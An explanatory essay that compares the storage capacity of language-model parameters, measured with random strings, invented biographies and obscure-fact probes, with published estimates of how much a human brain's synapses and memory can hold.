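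Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Acting at that point is more cautious than waiting for proof that a model has reached the threshold, and it depends less on an accurate forecast. However, a developer will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be below the threshold.

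## How much can a model's parameters store?

A model's file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The file is just as large before training, when the parameters are random numbers, so its size does not show how much the model has learned.

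File size does set an upper limit, as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves by counting. W parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bW) possible settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. If a model must be able to store any combination of answers to K questions, each with V possible answers, there are V^K combinations. It therefore needs

bW ≥ K log₂ V

For example, 1,000 founding years, each drawn from 512 possible years, contain 9,000 bits of information, so a network needs at least 1,125 parameters of 8 bits each to store them. In experiments, trained networks need several times as many.

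### Measuring capacity with random strings

Measuring how much a model has stored is hard with ordinary text, because the model may predict a sentence well either by having memorized that sentence or by having learned the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out the second explanation by training networks on random strings.

Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, a token contains 11 bits and a string contains 704. No token helps to predict another, so a network can predict a string's tokens better than chance only if it has stored something about that string.

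The researchers measured memorization through compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to write a string in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole string. The number of memorized bits is 704 minus this compressed length.

| Probability of each correct token | Compressed length | Memorized bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2,048 (guessing) | 704 | 0 |
| 1/32 | 320 | 384 |
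| 1/2 | 64 | 640 |
| 1 | 0 | 704 |

They then trained the same network design on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the memorized bits. The networks memorized small sets completely, so at first the total rose with the number of strings. It eventually stopped rising, and the level it reached is the network's capacity. A network with a million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 million bits could store about 5,100 strings in full. If trained on twice as many, it would store about half of their information.

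Morris and colleagues found that storage plateaued at about 3.6 bits per parameter in networks with roughly 80,000 to 20 million parameters. Individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. The paper also describes models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but those were used in a different experiment, not to estimate capacity.

Most networks in the study stored each parameter in 16 bits. When the researchers trained with 32 bits instead, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the file size therefore let the networks store about 9 percent more.

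These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a network with 2.2 million parameters. The network had stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The measure should be close to zero for random strings that were not in the training data, and it was less than a quarter of a bit per string.

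Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that had to memorize random answers to short equations, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 evidently does not apply to every transformer. It is unclear what lowered the result, because their networks learned one token per example instead of 64 and also differed in design and training.

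### Memorization and generalization on real text

In real text, a model can also save space by learning patterns. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply could produce the answer without having stored it. To separate memorization from learned patterns, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. When a model predicted its training text better than the reference model did, they counted only that difference, in bits, as memorization.

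When the set of web texts was small, the networks mostly memorized it. Their predictions on new text were worst when the training data held about as much information as the networks could store, and improved once it held more. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store every example separately has to rely on what the examples have in common.

With the largest training sets, the networks could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages just as often. Unusual passages were an exception. A network with 20 million parameters, trained mostly on English, could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from its first token.

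Current models train on far more data than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 did, it has a capacity of about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny part of the text. Morris and colleagues predicted that for such models, no one could tell from the loss whether an average passage had been in the training data. They tested the formula behind this prediction on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it was accurate to within about four percentage points.

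However, a network can generalize before it fills its capacity. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, which is related to the clock arithmetic used to study grokking. Some learned the rule immediately, although they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training examples.

Song and Ye explain this by speed. In their experiments, the time needed to memorize random answers depended on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

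passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

Memorizing the answers takes about 37 passes if they would fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. A network that can learn the rule in 500 passes would therefore memorize the answers before learning the rule in the first case, but after learning it in the second. This fits the observation that the long delay known as grokking appeared only in the larger networks.

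### Facts in invented biographies

Random strings show how much a network can hold, but people usually want to know how many facts it can recall. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this with biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's details at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
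|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined the city. The names added about 7 bits per person in a set of a million people.

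Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best networks of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. These results suggest that a network with about 30 million parameters could learn a million biographies almost perfectly if each fact appeared 1,000 times.

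Different wordings of the same fact all count as appearances. A single pass through a large collection of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times but the opening year of a small museum only once or twice.

Varied wording also affects whether a model can use what it has stored. In earlier work, the same researchers found that a network trained on only one version of each biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. A network trained on many versions could answer questions such as when a person was born, after some further training on such questions. The 2-bit figure includes only information that the researchers could extract in this way.

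Junk text in the training data reduces how many facts a model can store. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each fact appeared 100 times, networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a special token at the start of each useful text raised that to half. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by starting each page with the name of its website, since a model can learn which sites are informative.

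Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts networks with 32 experts stored about three quarters as much per parameter as dense networks, although they used less than 9 percent of their parameters for each token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed small models, also suggests that knowledge of rare words depends on total rather than active parameters, but it included only two mixture-of-experts models.

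### Why the two figures differ

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in names and personal details, although their networks also had to learn the sentences around them. Morris and colleagues counted every token. They also trained for much longer, running a million steps with 2,048 strings each, so each string in a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. Both differences would make the Morris team's figure higher, but neither team tested how much each contributes.

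Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that such estimates are too low because earlier researchers trained too briefly and did not tune the training settings enough. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize each set perfectly. Width means how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts the network could store by a constant factor.

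This doesn't mean that a few more parameters can store vastly more facts. Basareh and colleagues report the size of the network separately from its embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every entity and relation in the data. The table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew much faster than the width. They also cite a mathematical result in which the number of parameters needed is roughly the square root of the number of facts. About a thousand parameters could then store a million yes-or-no facts, but by the counting argument, each parameter would need about a thousand bits.

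### How much could a trillion parameters hold?

If the measured figures for bits per parameter apply to much larger models, multiplying them by a trillion gives the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

| Contents of a trillion parameters | Bits per parameter | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The file itself, at 16 bits | 16 | 2 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 0.45 |
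| Facts that appeared 1,000 times | 2 | 0.25 |
| Facts that appeared 100 times | 1 | 0.125 |
| Facts that appeared 1,000 times, after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The usual estimate for a trillion-parameter model is therefore 0.25 to 0.45 terabytes, or about an eighth to a quarter of its 16-bit file. This is a long extrapolation, because such a model is 50,000 times the size of the largest network in the random-string measurements and 2,000 times the size of the largest in the biography experiments.

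The estimate of 0.25 terabytes may well be too high for facts. Most models of this size are mixtures of experts, which would lower the figure to about 0.19 terabytes if they lose as much capacity as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments did. Their training data also include a lot of junk and many facts that appear only a few times.

Even so, a model's parameters have room for a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 2 gigabytes. They based this estimate on a word count, so it is only a rough comparison.

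### Estimating size from obscure facts

To estimate the sizes of closed models, Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author Yuanzhi Li) used 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li set the levels by testing six models of increasing size. A question is at the third level, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters can answer it but one with 7 billion can't. The seventh level contains questions that all six models got wrong.

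Li removed 89 faulty or ambiguous questions and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. When Li estimated each model's size from the results of the others, the estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.5. The 90 percent range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters means roughly 0.3 to 3 trillion.

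The test measures how obscure a fact can be before a model no longer recalls it. It does not measure bits per parameter, because at about 9 bits per answer, all 1,400 answers total about 12,600 bits, which a few thousand parameters could hold.

A fact can be more obscure than its subject. Models gave the correct founding year more often for journals than for towns with similar coverage on Wikipedia. For the most widely covered subjects, they got 73 percent of names right but only 47 percent of years. According to Li, this is because a famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, while its opening year appears in few. This explanation is consistent with the effect of repetition in the invented biographies.

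*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found a serious scoring problem in the first version of the paper. Li subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper stated the opposite. This helped small models, which guess more often, and brought their scores closer to those of large ones, so a slightly higher score implied a much larger model. This problem and the faulty questions explain why the critics' estimate for GPT-5.5 was so much lower than Li's.

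Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, which just includes the critics' figure of about 1.5 trillion.

Models that decline to answer also appear smaller than they are. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes the difference to Opus 4.8's more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

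The critics also questioned how much better total parameters predict knowledge than active ones. Most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The typical error in estimating size was only about 13 percent larger for active parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments strengthen the case for total parameters, because their networks kept most of their capacity while using a small share of their parameters at a time.

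A fixed limit on bits per parameter would explain Li's finding that newer models know no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But scores would also stay flat if obscure facts had remained equally rare in the training data, so the finding doesn't prove that the models have reached such a limit.

### Context, search and skills

Bits per parameter measure only what a model stored in its weights during training. A model can also use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at once. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds at most about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes. That is far less than 0.25 terabytes, but the model can quote from the window after a single reading. A fact may have to appear hundreds of times in training before the parameters store it reliably. A model with a search tool can look up far more than its parameters can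 hold.

Skills are harder to measure in bits, because a short rule can replace a long list of facts. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock could answer 12,769 sums. Storing all the answers separately would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule that produces them is much shorter. Song and Ye found direct evidence that learning a rule can take less space than memorizing examples. On several versions of their division task, the smallest networks that succeeded were, by their estimate, slightly too small to have memorized the training examples.

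Two models can also have the same skill but store very different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, to do three-digit addition. Some learned by imitating worked answers and others by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapters that learned by imitation had stored about three times as much information about their particular training examples as those trained by reinforcement learning.

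## How much can a human brain store?

Most published estimates fall between about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) and 2 × 10¹⁶ bits (2.5 petabytes, or 2,500 terabytes). They differ more than a millionfold mainly because they measure different things. Most of the high figures are estimates of physical capacity, calculated by multiplying the number of synapses by the information each could hold. The low ones are behavioural estimates, based on what people remember in tests. The two need not agree, just as a language model's file size doesn't show how much it has learned.

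*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) mentions a still higher figure, an early estimate of 10²⁰ bits by the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate counts all the impulses that a brain conducts in a lifetime, most of which probably leave no lasting memory.

### Counting neurons and synapses

The most widely accepted estimate is that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers obtained it by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei of neurons and counting them in small samples. Other methods have given different totals. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) lists published figures from 30 billion to 125 billion, and many textbooks give 100 billion.

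About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer essential for language and planning, has 10 to 20 billion in most studies. One normal brain can have more than twice as many cortical neurons as another.

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in microscope images of tiny pieces of tissue, then scaling up by the volume of the brain or the number of neurons. The results are hard to reconcile. Nowinski cites a standard textbook's figure of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, but also an estimate of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the cortex. In another study, samples of cortex had about 30,000 synapses per neuron, which would imply 3 to 6 × 10¹⁴ in the cortex.

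Most estimates of the number of synapses in the brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, so the count is uncertain by a factor of ten. Multiplying 30,000 connections per neuron by all 86 billion neurons would give far too high a total, because most neurons in the cerebellum receive only a few connections.

### How many strengths can a synapse have?

A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold one bit. A synapse can hold more if the brain sets its strength precisely enough for many levels to be distinguishable. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues measured this precision in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), using pairs of synapses that should have had equal strengths.

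Many synapses are on spines, tiny bulges on a neuron's receiving branches, or dendrites. Synapses on larger spines are generally stronger, so the researchers used the volume of a spine's head as a measure of strength. Sometimes a neuron's output fibre, or axon, connects twice to the same dendrite. The two synapses have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain adjusts them.

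The researchers reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of facts and events. The block contained 287 complete spines. They analysed 10 pairs from this block and 7 from two other rats. In a typical pair, one spine head was about 12 percent larger than the other, while the largest head in the data had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Two synapses from the same axon on different dendrites were no more alike than synapses chosen at random.

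To convert this precision into bits, the researchers calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit between the smallest and the largest:

number of sizes = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Here 0.083 is the typical variation within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The factor 1.015 comes from requiring that an ideal observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Each size is then about 17 percent larger than the one before. A synapse with 26 possible sizes could hold 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26. Requiring 76 percent instead of 69 gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result doesn't depend much on this choice.

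The estimate depends on just 17 pairs of synapses from one part of the brain in three young rats. Reading a synapse's strength this precisely also takes many impulses, because a synapse often fails to release its chemical signal when an impulse arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one impulse in five would have to average across 581 impulses, which takes almost ten minutes at one impulse per second.

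In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers returned to the data. This time they used 10 pairs and sorted 288 spines into size classes, whose width depended on the variation within pairs. They found 24 classes, with a standard error of about 5. A synapse would hold 4.6 bits if every class were equally common, but some were more common than others, so the estimate fell to 4.1 bits. This is a useful check on the calculation but not independent evidence, because the spines came from the same block of tissue.

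Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. They combined published measurements from many mammals, including mice, cats, dolphins and humans. They calculated how much the spines' volumes and surface areas varied relative to the smallest difference that could matter, rather than comparing pairs of spines. They estimated that difference from random fluctuations in actin, a protein that gives spines their shape. Changing that estimate by half can change the result by as much as 40 percent, so the choice of method could explain much of the disagreement with the rat studies.

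Differences in the size of synapses do not necessarily reflect memory. Karbowski and Urban found the most information, 4 to 5 bits, in the length of spines. But the rat pairs were poorly matched in neck length, so much of the variation in spine length probably does not record the neurons' past activity. In the human hippocampus, the information in spine length and head diameter also hardly changed between the ages of 2 and 71, although a 71-year-old has learned far more than a toddler. These measurements can indicate how much synapses could hold, but not how much a person has stored.

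### From one synapse to the whole brain

Multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses gives the physical capacity:

| Bits per synapse | With 10¹⁴ synapses | With 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 24 terabytes | 238 terabytes |
| 3.4 | 43 terabytes | 425 terabytes |
| 4.7 | 59 terabytes | 588 terabytes |

The number of synapses adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the number of bits in each. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 10¹⁴ synapses and 5 bits, and round the result to 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every possible combination of synapse strengths would produce a working brain.

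The rat pairs show another reason the total is too high. If two synapses always have nearly the same strength, the second adds almost no information, so the pair holds about 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. The multiplication also applies measurements from a few regions to the entire brain. In the cerebellum, Karbowski and Urban found that spines were much more uniform and held less than half the information their average size would allow.

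The total could instead be too low if brains also store memories outside synapses. Cook (2026) points out in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that lasting memories depend on which genes are active in a neuron's nucleus. Most neuroscientists still attribute memory mainly to synapses, and a memory spread across many of them could survive the loss of some. But these objections make it harder to treat a synapse count as a firm upper limit.

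### Where the petabyte figures come from

The claim that the brain holds a petabyte spread in January 2016, when the Salk Institute in California publicized the work of Bartol and colleagues. Terrence Sejnowski, the senior researcher, said the work raised estimates of the brain's capacity to at least a petabyte. The paper gives only the bits per synapse. At 4.7 bits each, a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, somewhat more than the usual range of estimates for the brain.

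Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), which announced the 2024 study, quotes Sejnowski as saying that the brain can store ten times more than previously thought, but it doesn't specify the earlier estimate. Samavat and colleagues contrast their result with the assumption that synapses are one-bit switches, but that would make the increase only four- or fivefold. Their figures are not an increase over the 2015 one, since they are slightly lower.

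The figure of 2.5 petabytes comes from a 2010 column in *Scientific American Mind* by the psychologist Paul Reber, who did not show a calculation for it. Even if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each would have to store 20 bits to reach that total. A synapse would then need about a million distinguishable strengths, far more than any measurement has found.

Nowinski also arrives at petabytes, but he is estimating the computer storage needed for a map of every connection in the brain, not how much the brain remembers. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the simplest complete map takes 6 petabytes, because each entry needs 14 bytes to identify the two neurons and their points of contact.

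### Why a network retrieves less than its synapses could hold

Memories share synapses, so they can interfere with one another. The Willshaw model, a simple memory network from 1969, shows how much this can reduce storage capacity. It has two groups of N neurons, with an on-or-off synapse from every neuron in the first group to every neuron in the second. A memory links k active neurons in the first group to k active neurons in the second, and storing it turns on all the synapses between them.

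The network recalls the memory by activating the k neurons in the first group. A neuron in the second group responds only if all k of its synapses from those neurons are on. The right neurons always respond, but a wrong one also responds if other memories have turned on all k of its synapses. If a fraction p of all synapses are on, the chance that a given wrong neuron responds is roughly p^k. Storing more memories raises p and so causes more errors.

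The network works best when about half its synapses are on, which happens after roughly

ln 2 × N²/k² memories

In a very large network with the best choice of k, the information it can retrieve is then at most

ln 2 × number of synapses, or about 0.69 bits per synapse

For example, suppose each group has 10,000 neurons and each memory activates 20 of them. Half of the 100 million synapses are on after about 173,000 memories. At that point, each wrong neuron has a one-in-a-million chance of responding, so about one recall in a hundred includes a mistake. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 neurons belong to a memory takes about 205 bits, so the network can retrieve about 35 million bits in total, while listing the states of all its synapses would take 100 million bits. If the network stores 500,000 memories instead, 86 percent of its synapses are on, and each recall activates about 550 wrong neurons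 along with the 20 right ones.

Continuous learning reduces capacity further. In the Willshaw model, synapses only turn on, so a network that keeps learning eventually becomes useless. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, studied a version in which synapses can also turn off. It can keep learning by gradually losing old memories, but its capacity is lower. They also found that networks of realistic size reached only 20 to 40 percent of the capacity predicted for infinitely large ones.

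A different design can retrieve still less. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, describe an example by the physicist John Hopfield in which 1,000 neurons store descriptions of people. Each description lists 50 properties with 20 possible values each, which takes about 216 bits. The network can complete a partial description, but it can store only several hundred descriptions. If it stores 300, it holds about 65,000 bits in roughly a million on-off synapses.

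Brains can also grow new synapses and remove unused ones, which makes better use of those that remain. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, describe a small network with 49 synapses that works exactly as before after losing the 21 that are off. This raises the information per synapse by three quarters. Some of that information is now in the pattern of connections, so estimates based only on synaptic strength miss it. Nobody knows how these gains and losses balance in a real brain.

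### Landauer's estimate from memory tests

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember without considering synapses. According to Merkle, he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables or short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they often answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Many experiments also tested people who had never encountered the material. Landauer used the difference between the two groups' scores so that correct guesses would not count as memory.

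He converted the results into bits and divided by the time people had spent studying, which gave close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate for 16 hours a day, a person would accumulate 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes, in 70 years. This estimate assumes that people learn all day at the rate they do in experiments, and it ignores forgetting after the test.

Landauer also estimated how many words Stanford students knew and how many bits each word required. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) explains that all his estimates gave a total of around 10⁹ bits. Some teaching materials credit him with an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits, which is much closer to estimates based on synapses than to his own.

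Merkle considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The agreement between different materials is still impressive. But the method counts only information that helps people answer the test questions, so they may have stored details the tests did not reveal.

Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language, concluding that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with a range of 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Nearly all of this is word meanings, for which they assumed 40,000 words, 300 dimensions of meaning per word and one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take about 400,000 bits and grammar only about 700. The total depends heavily on the assumptions about meaning, but even the upper figure is about 4 percent of 10⁹ bits.

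### Memory for thousands of pictures

People can recognize thousands of pictures after seeing each one only once. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people long series of photographs and later asked them which of two pictures they had seen before. After 10,000 pictures, they chose correctly 83 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

This doesn't prove that they had stored the pictures in detail. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the old and new pictures were quite different, so remembering "a dog on a beach" might have been enough. Brady and colleagues tested this in 2008 by showing people pictures of 2,500 objects. People correctly chose the picture they had seen 93 percent of the time when the new one showed a different kind of object, and still did so 87 or 88 percent of the time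 when it showed another object of the same kind or the same object in a different state.

*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains how Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's to convert such scores into bits. The model gives every picture a random code of b bits, and people make mistakes only when a new picture has the same code as one they have seen. If they then guess between the two, after seeing n pictures their chance of error is approximately

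½ × (1 − e^(−n/2^b))

With 2,500 pictures and 14-bit codes, the error rate is 7 percent, which matches the 93 percent score. Brady and colleagues calculated 13.8 bits per picture, so all 2,500 pictures would take about 34,500 bits, or just over 4 kilobytes. The same formula gives about 18 kilobytes for the 10,000 pictures in Standing's experiment.

These totals are tiny because a code only has to distinguish a picture from the others in the test, without containing enough information to redraw it. The estimate also depends on the size of the test. A score of 93 percent on only 100 pictures would give 9.4 bits per picture, even if people remembered each one as well as in a larger test. The results therefore set a minimum on what people stored about each picture.

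The estimate also depends on the type of test. *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual memory, notes that other recognition tests have suggested a more modest capacity, although what people did remember was no less detailed.

### How much can a person take in over a lifetime?

Zheng and Meister estimate a limit on the total in another way, from how quickly information can enter memory. They estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, types about 10 characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. In a memory competition, the record holder memorized a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. The order of the cards contains 226 bits, so the rate was about 18 bits per second.

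At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in 100 years, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 gigabytes for information inherited through the genome, which brings their total to roughly 5 gigabytes. Even at 50 bits per second, the highest rate they list for any activity, the person would take in only 20 gigabytes. Their estimate of the brain's physical capacity is about ten thousand times their 5-gigabyte total, which would leave room for very inefficient or repetitive storage.

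This argument assumes that people don't learn large amounts without noticing. The eyes alone send the brain far more than 10 bits per second, and some of that might change synapses without affecting what a person can report. In reply, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired the visual areas of their brains. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

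The example shows that extensive rewiring can reflect very little information. But it involves only one, unusually simple feature of the world, and people also learn to recognize voices, keep their balance and judge distances, mostly without being able to explain how. The limit of a few gigabytes is therefore more convincing for the facts and events people can recall than for everything a brain learns.

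## Can bits in parameters be compared with bits in synapses?

A language model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits if each parameter held 3.6 bits, as in smaller networks trained on random strings. If each synapse holds 4.7 bits, the figure from rat tissue, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has a physical capacity of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 130 times as much as the model. But Landauer estimated from memory tests that a person remembers only about 10⁹ bits, and the model's capacity is about 3,600 times that amount.

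The order reverses because the first brain figure counts every state the synapses could be in, while the second counts only what people showed they had learned. The model's figure is a measured limit on what networks can store and reproduce, so it matches neither of them. Better-matched pairs give smaller gaps:

| Model | Brain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured storage limit, 3.6 × 10¹² bits | Physical capacity, 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | Brain 130 times larger |
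| Measured storage limit, 3.6 × 10¹² bits | Landauer's estimate, 10⁹ bits | Model 3,600 times larger |
| File size at 16 bits per parameter, 1.6 × 10¹³ bits | Physical capacity, 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | Brain 29 times larger |
| Measured storage limit, 3.6 × 10¹² bits | Retrieval limit of 0.69 bits per synapse, 6.9 × 10¹³ bits | Brain 19 times larger |
| Knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, 1.4 × 10¹⁰ bits | Landauer's estimate, 10⁹ bits | Model 14 times larger |

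The third row compares physical states in the language model and the brain. The fourth compares what each could retrieve, although the brain's figure is the theoretical limit of the simple Willshaw model. The last row compares contents and assumes that the language model has learned everything in those sources.

Even when capacity is compared with capacity and contents with contents, the brain comes out larger on the first measure and the model on the second. These results are compatible, since a brain may be able to store more than a model and still hold fewer facts that a test can detect.

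All the ratios are rough. With 10¹⁵ synapses instead of 10¹⁴, the ratio in the first row rises to about 1,300 to 1 in the brain's favor. The number of bits per parameter is also uncertain, since Song and Ye measured only about 0.8 in their networks.

### Parameters and neurons

Comparing parameters with neurons is cruder, because the counterpart of a neuron is a unit, not a parameter. The toy network with 22 parameters had only six units. A trillion parameters is nearly twelve times the brain's 86 billion neurons, but that ratio doesn't show that the model is larger than the brain.

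Large models also have far fewer units than parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with 385 experts each, and each expert has 3,072 units in the middle, which makes about 72 million units in total. The brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Each of the model's units has about 21,500 weights, which is comparable to the thousands or tens of thousands of synapses on many cortical neurons.

It therefore makes more sense to compare parameters with synapses. In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get about 600 trillion, and suggests that the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4. This implies that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not published the model's size. In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) compares 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters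 and calls such comparisons crude.

### What parameters and synapses have in common

A weight and a synapse both determine how strongly one unit or neuron affects another, and both change with learning. A learning rule designed for artificial units can even work in a realistic simulated neuron. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) applied the rule for the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, to a detailed simulation of a cortical cell. Adjusting the cell's synapses trained it to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two groups.

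According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, networks that learn to classify images or to navigate develop internal representations like those in the brain areas that do these tasks. This suggests that brains and networks may learn in similar ways, but it is still unclear how a brain could carry out backpropagation, the method used to adjust a network's weights. Stone writes that most researchers consider backpropagation in the brain biologically implausible.

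A synapse count can also set an upper limit on storage, by the same counting argument that applies to parameters. If the brain stores lasting information only in the strengths of its synapses, it can't hold more than those strengths can physically encode, whether or not a synapse works like a parameter.

### Synapses keep changing, but weights usually don't

Changes in a synapse can last from seconds to years. Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) explains that the brain learns continuously, as the timing of impulses strengthens some connections and weakens others, while artificial networks learn in training phases separate from their normal use. The networks that stored 3.6 bits per parameter were trained repeatedly on one fixed set of strings, while a brain has to keep old memories as it adds new ones.

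Language models also lose information when they keep learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one new fact and then on ten others. Afterward, the model could use the first fact only 8 or 9 percent of the time if it had learned the later facts from a single repeated statement, but 44 to 48 percent of the time if it had learned them from varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made little difference.

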